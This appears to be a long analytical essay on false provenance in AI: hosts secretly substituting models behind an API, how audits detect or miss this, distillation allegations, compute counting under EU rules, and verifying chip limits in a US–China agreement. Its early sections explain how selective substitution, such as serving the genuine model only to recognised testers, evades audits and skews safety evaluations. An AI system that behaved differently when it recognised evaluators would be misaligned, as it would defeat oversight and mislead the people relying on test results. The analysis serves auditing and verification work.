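Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest token. The paper presents these results as showing that the audit detects substitution without flagging honest adjustments. That holds for small changes of temperature. But if a host changed only how long the model reasons, the audit would flag it 61 per cent of the time, not far below the 78 per cent for swapping the model.

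If 10 of 100 gateways swapped the model, 20 changed only the reasoning effort and 70 changed only the temperature a little, the audit would flag about 26 of them, and only 8 of those would have swapped the model. The estimated share is more informative than the flag, since 0.53 is well above 0.14. But the true share in the last row was 1, so the audit underestimated a complete substitution by almost half.

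### When only some requests go elsewhere

A host can try to avoid detection by replacing only some of its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers hosts that switch at random between the genuine model and a substitute, and hosts that recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the genuine model.

Random mixing weakens the two-sample test. If a host substitutes a fraction ρ of its answers, the average features of its output move only a fraction ρ of the way towards the other model's. The test statistic measures the square of that distance, so it falls to ρ² times its value for a full swap. At ρ = 0.1 it is a hundredth as large, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution. This is still affordable. Gao and colleagues paid 14 cents to run the Wikipedia test on the most expensive endpoint in their study, so a hundredfold increase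 would cost about $14.

Selective substitution is harder to detect, because extra samples don't help if the auditor's requests never meet the condition that triggers it. If DeepSeek relayed some requests to Claude, as alleged, an auditor who sent a million plain questions through the API would have found DeepSeek's model every time, while one who connected through a coding tool might have found Claude.

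### Scoring answers against the weights

Someone who holds the weights can check answers in another way, by recomputing how likely the named model was to write them.

An honest host can fail a test that reruns a prompt and checks for identical text, even with randomness switched off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other customers' requests they are processing at that moment. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The model then continues from that token, so the rest of the text can be very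 different.

The auditor can avoid this by running the service's answer through their own copy of the model instead of generating new text. They feed in the answer one token at a time and record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Because every token comes from the answer, a small difference early on cannot change the tokens that follow. If the named model produced the answer, very unlikely tokens will appear about as often as their probabilities imply, whereas an answer from another model will usually contain too many of them.

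Rounding still limits how small an alteration the auditor can detect. The auditor has to tolerate differences as large as those rounding produces when a host runs the named model unaltered, so a host can compress the model and stay within that tolerance. Substituting a different model usually changes the probabilities by far more than rounding does.

Unknown settings cause more trouble, because an auditor who guesses them wrongly might accuse an honest host. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives one token a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent. The second token would appear about 1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 19 per cent of the time at 1.5. An auditor who assumed a temperature of 1 when the host used 1.5 would see nearly twice as many unlikely tokens as expected. Hosts also choose cut-offs that rule out rare tokens, penalties for repetition,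 and hidden instructions placed before the customer's question, and usually document none of this.

*API-TAIL* assumes that the auditor sends prompts and receives only text, without probabilities, and does not assume that the host uses the requested temperature. The auditor must then decide whether the named model could have written the answers under any reasonable settings, which is harder than comparing them with one reference copy. Each additional setting the auditor accepts also makes it easier for a dishonest host to substitute another model, since a closely related model's answers may look like the named model's answers at an unusual temperature.

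Recomputation has an advantage when substitution is rare because it scores each answer separately. A few substituted answers can then stand out as outliers, whereas an average over all the answers would hide them. *API-TAIL* focuses on this case because replacing a small share of answers saves the host money and leaves most responses unchanged, but it assumes that the host picks those requests at random.

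Recomputation also works on old records. Moonshot and DeepSeek have both published weights, so customers who saved their conversations from the period Anthropic describes could, in principle, score them against the model they thought they were using. They would need the complete prompts and the version the company was supposed to be running. A bad score would show that the named model probably did not write the answers, but not that Claude did. Nobody appears to have published such a test, which would be much better evidence than Anthropic's counts or the companies' silence.

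For closed models such as Claude and GPT, only the developer and anyone it trusts can do this. Others have to rely on what customers can see, which is shrinking. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, partly to make stolen transcripts less useful for training, but this also keeps the full reasoning from auditors. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes to identify the model afterwards from those summaries alone, without controlling the prompts or settings.

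A host could also supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the model it named. Gao and colleagues dismissed this in 2024 as too slow, citing a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for one prediction by a small image classifier.

### What an evaluator has tested

Researchers often test models for safety or ability through an API, sometimes a third party's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* warns that undisclosed model substitution invalidates benchmarks run this way. The tester's measurements are real, but they are attributed to the wrong model.

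The error can make a model look worse or better than it is. Anyone who judged Gemini's medical knowledge by the proxy in the CISPA test would have concluded that it was very poor. Kimi, however, could look safer than it is. Suppose a tester sent Kimi dangerous requests during those ten days, Moonshot relayed them to Claude, and Claude refused. The tester would report that Kimi refuses dangerous requests. A company that downloaded Kimi's weights because of that result would be running a model the tester had never examined, without the safeguards that produced the refusals.

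If Anthropic's account of DeepSeek is right, tests of AI coding agents are particularly exposed, because evaluators commonly run those tests through the kind of coding tool DeepSeek was allegedly looking for.

Honest providers may also update a model, its software or its hidden instructions without changing the name, so a result from March may not describe what customers get in June. Evaluators can limit the problem by running the model themselves if its weights are published. If they aren't, evaluators can save every raw answer with its date, endpoint and settings, which takes little effort. They can later repeat some of the prompts and apply the two-sample test with the earlier answers as the reference. This shows whether the service has changed since, but not whether it was genuine to begin with.

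A passing result covers only requests like those the evaluator sent. If a host can recognise testers by their accounts, software or questions, it can reserve the genuine model for them. To find out what customers get, evaluators therefore have to use ordinary accounts, the same tools as customers, and questions that are not in any published benchmark.

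## How false histories distort counts of computing power

Governments rely on two counts of computing power when they limit AI or forecast its progress. The chip stock is the number of AI chips in existence, weighted by each type's speed, and analysts break it down by owner or country. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make one model. Outsiders cannot measure either directly, so they estimate both from company accounts, customs records and developers' statements. A false statement about where a chip went or what a model started from can therefore distort the total. Often only part of the count is wrong, which makes the error harder to notice.

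### The chip stock

For each type of chip, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by the speed of one, then adds up the results:

chip stock = sum over all types of (number of chips × operations per second of one chip)

Epoch AI expresses total computing power in H100-equivalents, comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second with Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, while a million A100s count as about 315,000. A false identity can therefore distort the total even when the number of chips is right. If a data centre's A100s are listed as H100s, its recorded computing power more than triples.

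*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts chips differently depending on the maker. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by estimated average prices. For Google's chips, it starts from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies them, and for Amazon's, from the size of the data centres that use them. Huawei discloses so little that the paper combines outside analysts' estimates.

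Epoch AI runs its calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and the range containing 90 per cent of the results. This range covers uncertainty about prices and volumes, but not bookkeeping mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected one such mistake, a failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category called "Other", which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. That honest error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China.

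The choice of unit also affects estimates of growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. How well agents run depends partly on memory and the links between chips, which a count of operations does not include.

### Smuggled chips in the wrong column

Diversion leaves estimates of the world's total computing power roughly accurate, because Nvidia reports the revenue from a server whether it ends up in Ohio or Shenzhen. But an analyst who breaks the total down by owner will attribute the server to whoever claimed to be buying it, and a front company in Southeast Asia would probably be counted under "Other".

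Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent China about 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent. The share would be about 7 per cent at the low end of the range and about 13 per cent at the high end, where most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

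Epoch AI reached that estimate in two ways. It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

Nearly nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and the one linked to Supermicro. The 50,000 chips counted for Megaspeed are the difference between the 136,000 GPUs it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia reportedly found at its sites. The missing chips may not be in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them are. The assumed detection rate is even less certain. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent, influenced by figures for tax evasion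 and corporate fraud, and allows anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two calculations narrowed the range. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two calculations are independent, but several of the same cases appear in both, and both depend on what journalists were able to find. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range. Since 30 April 2026 the explorer has included smuggled chips as a separate category, but users have to switch it on, so the default view still shows the lower Chinese share.

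Customs records allow a different kind of check, because two countries record each shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap may be innocent, since importers often record where goods were made and exporters where they are going next. A Malaysian server sent through Hong Kong could then count as an import from Malaysia in China's records but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. The comparison is still useful because a smuggler has to deceive customs in the exporting country but has much less reason to deceive customs in China, where selling these chips is legal.

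In Epoch AI's customs-based count, about 10 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 per cent is in the United States. The 10 per cent figure does not correct the 5 per cent figure, because it counts chips by location instead of owner and runs to a later date. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so a Chinese laboratory that trains a model on rented chips in a Malaysian data centre adds nothing to the Chinese total, even if everyone has told the truth.

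Counting by inspection could also get the world total wrong, because an inspector might count a dummy server in one country while someone else counts the real one in another. The Federal Reserve (2026) avoids some of these problems by including only verified Chinese systems and describing the result as a lower bound. That description is fair, but people who compare the lower bound with a more complete American figure will overestimate the gap between the two countries.

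### Misattributed dies and next year's output

Huawei's use of TSMC dies distorts forecasts of its chip stock, because Huawei cannot replace those dies from the same source once its stockpile runs out. Counts of existing chips are unaffected, because an Ascend processor does the same work whichever foundry made it.

The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend processors, while Epoch AI estimated 800,000. You et al. suggest that the department may have counted only processors made entirely in China. If so, both figures could be right: Huawei could have added 800,000 Ascends to the stock but been able to make only 200,000 without foreign parts.

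If a forecaster expects Chinese factories to double their output in a year, starting from Huawei's total of 800,000 processors gives 1.6 million, while starting from the 200,000 made in China gives 400,000. Treating 200,000 as Huawei's entire output is the opposite mistake, and would leave three quarters of that year's Ascends out of China's stock. Longer forecasts also depend on where components come from. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

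### Training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the standard formula for the operations used to train a model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed the developer achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If the number of chips changes during training, or if training has separate stages such as pretraining and fine-tuning, the developer applies the formula to each period or stage and adds the results.

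A second method needs no information about chips. For many large language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. An outsider with the published weights can check P but has to trust the developer about D. With the hardware formula, the outsider has to trust the developer about nearly everything, including which chips it used. A laboratory that trained on smuggled chips would have a reason to misstate N or H.

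Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission accepts an estimate of the number of operations if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent.

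### When a stage is missing

Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 came from the base model. The following example uses the same proportion with invented totals. A developer takes an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and trains it further with 9 × 10²⁴ of its own. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. If the developer doesn't mention the base model, it declares only 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, and nothing in the declaration suggests that the figure is incomplete.

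The omitted stage is a third of the declared figure, just outside the Commission's 30 per cent margin. If the base model had supplied a fifth of the total instead of a quarter, the omission would have been within the margin. The margin is for honest uncertainty, so a developer may not use it to leave out a stage it knows about. But a regulator who checked the declared figure against an independent estimate of the total could not tell a hidden base model of that size from an ordinary estimating error.

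The Commission's rules on what to include in the total are fairly detailed.

| Computing used for | Does it count towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|
| Training the base model whose weights the developer starts from | Yes |
| The developer's own pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
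| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Evaluation and safety testing | No |

The rule on discarded samples matters because developers often generate far more samples than they use. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing used to generate all 100.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the legal provider of the result if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original took. In the invented example, that threshold is 10²⁴ operations, and the developer used nine times as many. Its documentation then has to cover only its own changes, because the base model's developer is assumed to have documented the rest. But people won't look for the base model's documentation if they don't know there is a base model.

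A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute has to use a substitute limit, which is a third of 10²³ operations for a base model without systemic risk. In the example, this would lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², a thirtieth of the original limit. When the base developer doesn't disclose its training compute, the burden therefore falls on honest companies that make small changes.

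The rule also leaves a gap even when no one makes a false statement. Suppose a model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and two companies in turn each add 30 per cent to the operations behind the model they received, bringing the total to just over 10²⁵. If each company compares its work with the model it received, neither reaches one third, so neither becomes a provider under this test. The Commission calls the test indicative and assesses cases individually, so it could still step in if it knew about the whole chain.

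Adding up training compute by country can count the same work twice. Dror Poleg charts national shares using Epoch AI's database of notable models, and splits a model equally between countries when it is associated with more than one. Suppose the base model in the example is Chinese, the later developer is American, and a database lists both models with their full totals. The American model's 12 units of compute include the Chinese model's 3, so the listed totals add up to 15 although the two companies used only 12. China's share comes out at 20 per cent instead of 25. If the database labelled the later model as both American and Chinese and split it equally, China's share would be 60 per cent.

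If the American developer hides the base model and declares only its own 9 units, the national shares are still correct. The omission that keeps the model's declared total below the EU threshold also prevents double counting between countries. Analysts therefore need a separate figure for each stage of training, which they can count toward every model built on that stage but only once toward national totals.

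### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The best-known dispute about the cost of training a model concerns DeepSeek-V3. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* traces the claimed cost, roughly $5.6 million, to the technical report that DeepSeek published in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments.

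Many readers missed that limit. When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by $590 billion in a day. The Soufan Center (2025) names the cost claim as a major reason for the drop and calls it misleading because research usually accounts for much of a model's cost. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives roughly $6 million as the reported training cost of R1, although DeepSeek had published that figure for V3 alone.

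In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued advisory AA26-251A on distillation by Chinese companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, the agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading. That is a fair description of how people used the number, but a weaker criticism of DeepSeek's report, which stated the main exclusion next to the number.

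The dispute over cost barely affects the compute count. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 for this purpose, so under the Commission's assumptions, 2.8 million H800 hours come to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold. Including DeepSeek's earlier research would raise the cost but not the count, because the Commission also excludes exploratory research.

Undisclosed distillation would be a more serious omission, since it would change V3's lineage. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that a campaign running since late 2024 contributed to the training of V3 and R1 and targeted models including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those three came out after DeepSeek published V3 and R1, so they could only have contributed to later updates. The GPT-4 variants on the same list are more plausible sources for the original versions. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House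 Select Committee on China, says that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples at first. Collecting those would have cost almost nothing compared with $5.6 million.

### How much distillation

The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Two days later, Anthropic published much larger numbers for its own models alone.

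| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

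The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Outsiders cannot check either count, but the two are compatible if the average rose to about 2.2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports.

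An exchange also isn't the same as a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Xiaomi used Claude partly to judge the quality of answers. Anthropic gives no token counts, so the amount of computing can't be worked out from the number of exchanges alone. Suppose Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, and the teacher used a trillion parameters for every token. At about two operations per parameter, the teacher would have used about 6 × 10²³ operations. If the average were 20,000 tokens, which is plausible for long coding tasks, the total would be 6 × 10²⁴, more than half the EU threshold.

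### Whether the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total

Under the Commission's rules, the computing that a teacher model uses to generate private training data counts towards the student model's total, but the computing used to train the teacher does not. If the teacher is closed, the student's developer can only roughly estimate the computing used to generate the data. The developer usually has no reliable figure for the computing used to train the teacher.

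The argument for including the teacher's training is that regulators count operations as a rough guide to what a model can do, and distillation lets a developer get more ability from fewer operations. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies allegedly collected. It says the research also found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a student trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could pose risks that the threshold is meant to catch in much larger models.

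Distillation varies widely in degree, which is a better reason than double counting to leave the teacher's compute out of the student's total. Double counting is a weak objection because the Commission already adds a base model's compute to the total of every model built on it. A developer who starts from published weights gets everything the earlier training produced, while one who collects outputs may get a few thousand examples or 151 million. CNAS (2026) notes that these examples can enter at any stage of training, including pretraining. Adding the teacher's whole total in every case would be absurd, because almost any model trained on recent web pages has learned from some text that another model wrote. Adding a fraction would require measuring how much ability passed from teacher to student, and there is no agreed way to do that.

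The Commission's exclusion is therefore reasonable as a rule for counting, provided that regulators don't treat a low count as proof of a weak model. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its count is below 10²⁵ operations. To use that power well, the Commission would need to know the total, which teacher model the developer used, and how much data the developer collected.

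Knowing about the teacher also helps with forecasting. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation. This resembles the problem with Huawei's imported dies. A student model's benchmark scores are a fair measure of what its developer has now, but a poor guide to what the developer could build next year without the teacher.

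## What false provenance does to an international agreement

The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on AI, but neither has announced a way to check that the other complies. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed superintelligence without discussing a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed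 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

That promise is also one of the hardest to check. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot tell from them whether an officer approved a strike. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The most detailed proposals are for data centres and depend on knowing which chips exist and who has them.

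### How inspectors would check a limit on computing

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design that much later work builds on. Governments would monitor the factories that make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023) and record each chip's serial number and owner in a directory. Owners would report resales and losses. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory and either visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, look for tampering, and read a log in which the chip's firmware had saved traces of the models it trained. The owner would then have to produce training records that explain those traces.

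An agreement needs more inspections if it covers smaller training runs. Shavit calculated that, at an owner with 100,000 chips, a 90 per cent chance of catching a prohibited run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ operations, would take about 24,000 checks a year. Catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would take only 60, because the run has to use far more of the chips. He estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

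*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four claims. Inspectors must establish that the parties did the computing they declared, that this computing followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared clusters. "Large-scale" means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A party that wants to cheat will target the claim that is easiest to fake, so the regime is about as reliable as its check on that claim.

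Other designs differ in what they would allow before the technical layers are ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require parties to locate and list their chips, move them to monitored sites within 120 days, and switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes possible rules that let development continue but require parties to give an independent body a cryptographic commitment for every saved version of a model. The commitment reveals nothing about the model, but it would not match if the party later substituted a different version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible for governments now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

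### The argument that false labels defeat inspection

The smuggling cases suggest that none of this verification would work. Inspectors start from a list of declared chips and owners, and those identities are easy to falsify. The Supermicro-linked defendants allegedly did it with a hair dryer and some stickers. The checks on power, networks and training apply to the machines on the list, so a party could list replicas, run the real machines somewhere else, and pass every inspection.

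This argument is right about some chips and some checks, and wrong about others.

### Where the list comes from

For chips made after an agreement begins, Shavit's directory would start from the factory's output, so a buyer who gave a false name would not hide any chips from the total. If the directory had existed when Sophgo allegedly ordered Huawei's dies from TSMC, it would have listed the right number of dies under the wrong owner. An inspector who asked Sophgo to produce a random sample would have found them missing. Shavit would hold the last recorded holder responsible for missing chips. The directory works only if every country with an advanced chip factory, including China, lets monitors in.

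The list of existing chips has to come mainly from owners and sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to divide up 20.2 million advanced AI chips. About 15.7 million belong to companies the data names, 1.1 million to owners in China, and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The ownership of the traced chips is uncertain too, because some of the recorded owners may be fronts.

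So the argument's starting point is much more accurate for old chips than for new ones.

### What it costs to fake a server

A false label costs little to make because it only has to look right. A fake server that must run an AI program when an inspector switches it on needs a working AI chip, so it costs nearly as much as a real one.

Suppose a data centre declares 2,000 servers, of which 100 are dummies with perfect labels. An inspector who only reads labels will find no dummies, even after reading all 2,000. Another inspector picks 59 servers at random, switches each one on, and runs a test that no dummy can pass. Because 95 per cent of the servers are genuine, the chance that all 59 are genuine is about 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The second inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy.

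If a test recognises a dummy with probability d, and dummies make up a share q of the servers, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is approximately

1 − (1 − d × q)ⁿ

| Test | Chance it recognises a dummy (d) | Chance of finding one in 59 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | 0 | 0 |
| A test that half the dummies pass | 0.5 | 78% |
| A test that no dummy passes | 1 | 95% |

Shavit's formula for catching a prohibited training run has the same structure. In his version, q is the share of chips the run must have used, and d is the chance that a chip saved a trace of it.

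The number of checks needed depends on the percentage of servers that are dummies and hardly at all on the total number of servers. If 5 per cent of 100,000 servers in fifty data centres were dummies, 59 checks drawn from the whole list would still be enough. Finding 20 dummies among 2,000 servers would take 277 checks, but 20 missing servers with eight GPUs each would hold only 160 chips, far below the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues.

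The calculation also assumes that the host cannot prepare. If inspectors announced their 59 choices a week ahead, the host could borrow 59 real servers and change the stickers. Inspectors should therefore choose on the spot and test at once. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a version that needs no visit. The owner would get 24 to 48 hours to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which leaves little time to bring them back from another country. Data centres already remove faulty chips (about 0.45 per cent a year in a study of 1,056 GPUs), so the requests would add little work. Embassy staff would still have to recognise a chip carrying another chip's number.

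Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to check the credentials of the people who receive them. According to the Supermicro-linked indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers to screen servers and cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip to confirm the result. Attestation can fail too. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies. A government could presumably do the same, so in practice d would be between 0 and 1.

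### Checks that do not need the list

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that no single method is foolproof but that several together can cover each other's gaps. This helps only if the methods have different gaps. Methods that rely on the same false list can all miss the same servers.

| Evidence | What inspectors compare | Would it expose dummies in place of real servers? |
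|---|---|---|
| Labels | Label and registry | No |
| Switching on a random sample | A server's behaviour and its declared type | Yes, but it would not locate the real ones |
| Power and network readings on site | Readings and declared equipment | Only if dummies are a large share |
| Re-running part of a declared training run | The new result and the declared one | No, if the remaining real servers did the work |
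| Factory output | Chips made and chips registered | No, because someone registered the real ones |
| Satellite images and grid records | Buildings, electrical loads and declared sites | Possibly, if the real servers went to one large site |
| Staff, informants and intelligence | What people know and what the party declared | Possibly |

Baker and colleagues propose metering the power a site's chips draw and comparing the readings with the work the party declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 2,000 servers with eight H100s each would draw about 21 megawatts. Replacing 100 of those servers with dummies would reduce the draw by about one megawatt, which an operator could attribute to idle servers. A site full of dummies would draw almost no power, so the readings would expose it immediately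 unless the owner had declared it as a warehouse. An agreement should therefore require every declared chip to be running or in sealed storage that inspectors can open.

The last two rows of the table are the main exceptions to the claim that everything depends on the list. Moving thousands of real servers and staging replicas takes many people, any of whom might talk, and Operation Gatekeeper began with a tip. Large-scale AI development also takes many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they add that a violator can keep the group small and watch it closely, and that automation will reduce the number of people who need to know. The Gatekeeper tip also went to a government that wanted to enforce its own law, whereas an employee who reports a violation by the state itself takes a far greater risk.

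### Whether a large cluster would show anyway

Defenders of verification reply that a cluster big enough to matter needs so much electricity, cooling and construction that false labels cannot hide it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes companies' publications and permits as not reliable enough on their own and proposes satellite images as an independent source. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s.

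The program can find the larger sites by their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think deliberate concealment could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Electricity records are less helpful, because bitcoin mines and smelters also draw a constant load. A state could also generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft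 carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

This reply is convincing for new sites with tens of thousands of chips, but less so for purchases, because construction and power use leave physical traces while purchases leave paperwork, which smugglers falsify. Company-1 ordered its servers openly under its own name, but the stated end user was false.

Power readings also cannot replace knowing what kind of chip is present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. A site that declared chips three years older than the ones it really had could draw the declared amount of power while doing about four times the declared computing. Neither a satellite nor a power meter would reveal the false label.

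### Whether a chip's history matters if inspectors can see its work

If inspectors could see what every chip in a building was doing, they might not care how the chips got there. Smuggling an H100 violates export law, but using it to train a permitted model doesn't violate an agreement that only restricts which models can be trained.

The harm false provenance does to an agreement depends on what the agreement restricts. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could verify a cap on how many chips a country owns without knowing how the chips are used. They would only have to establish that there were no undeclared clusters, which is the claim that false provenance threatens most. If the agreement instead restricts how companies use their chips, the history of any chip under observation matters much less. It still matters a little if inspectors rely on security features inside the chip,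 since a chip with altered firmware could produce a false log. Baker and colleagues prefer separate devices in the short term because both sides can examine them and add them to existing servers, though those devices also have technical problems.

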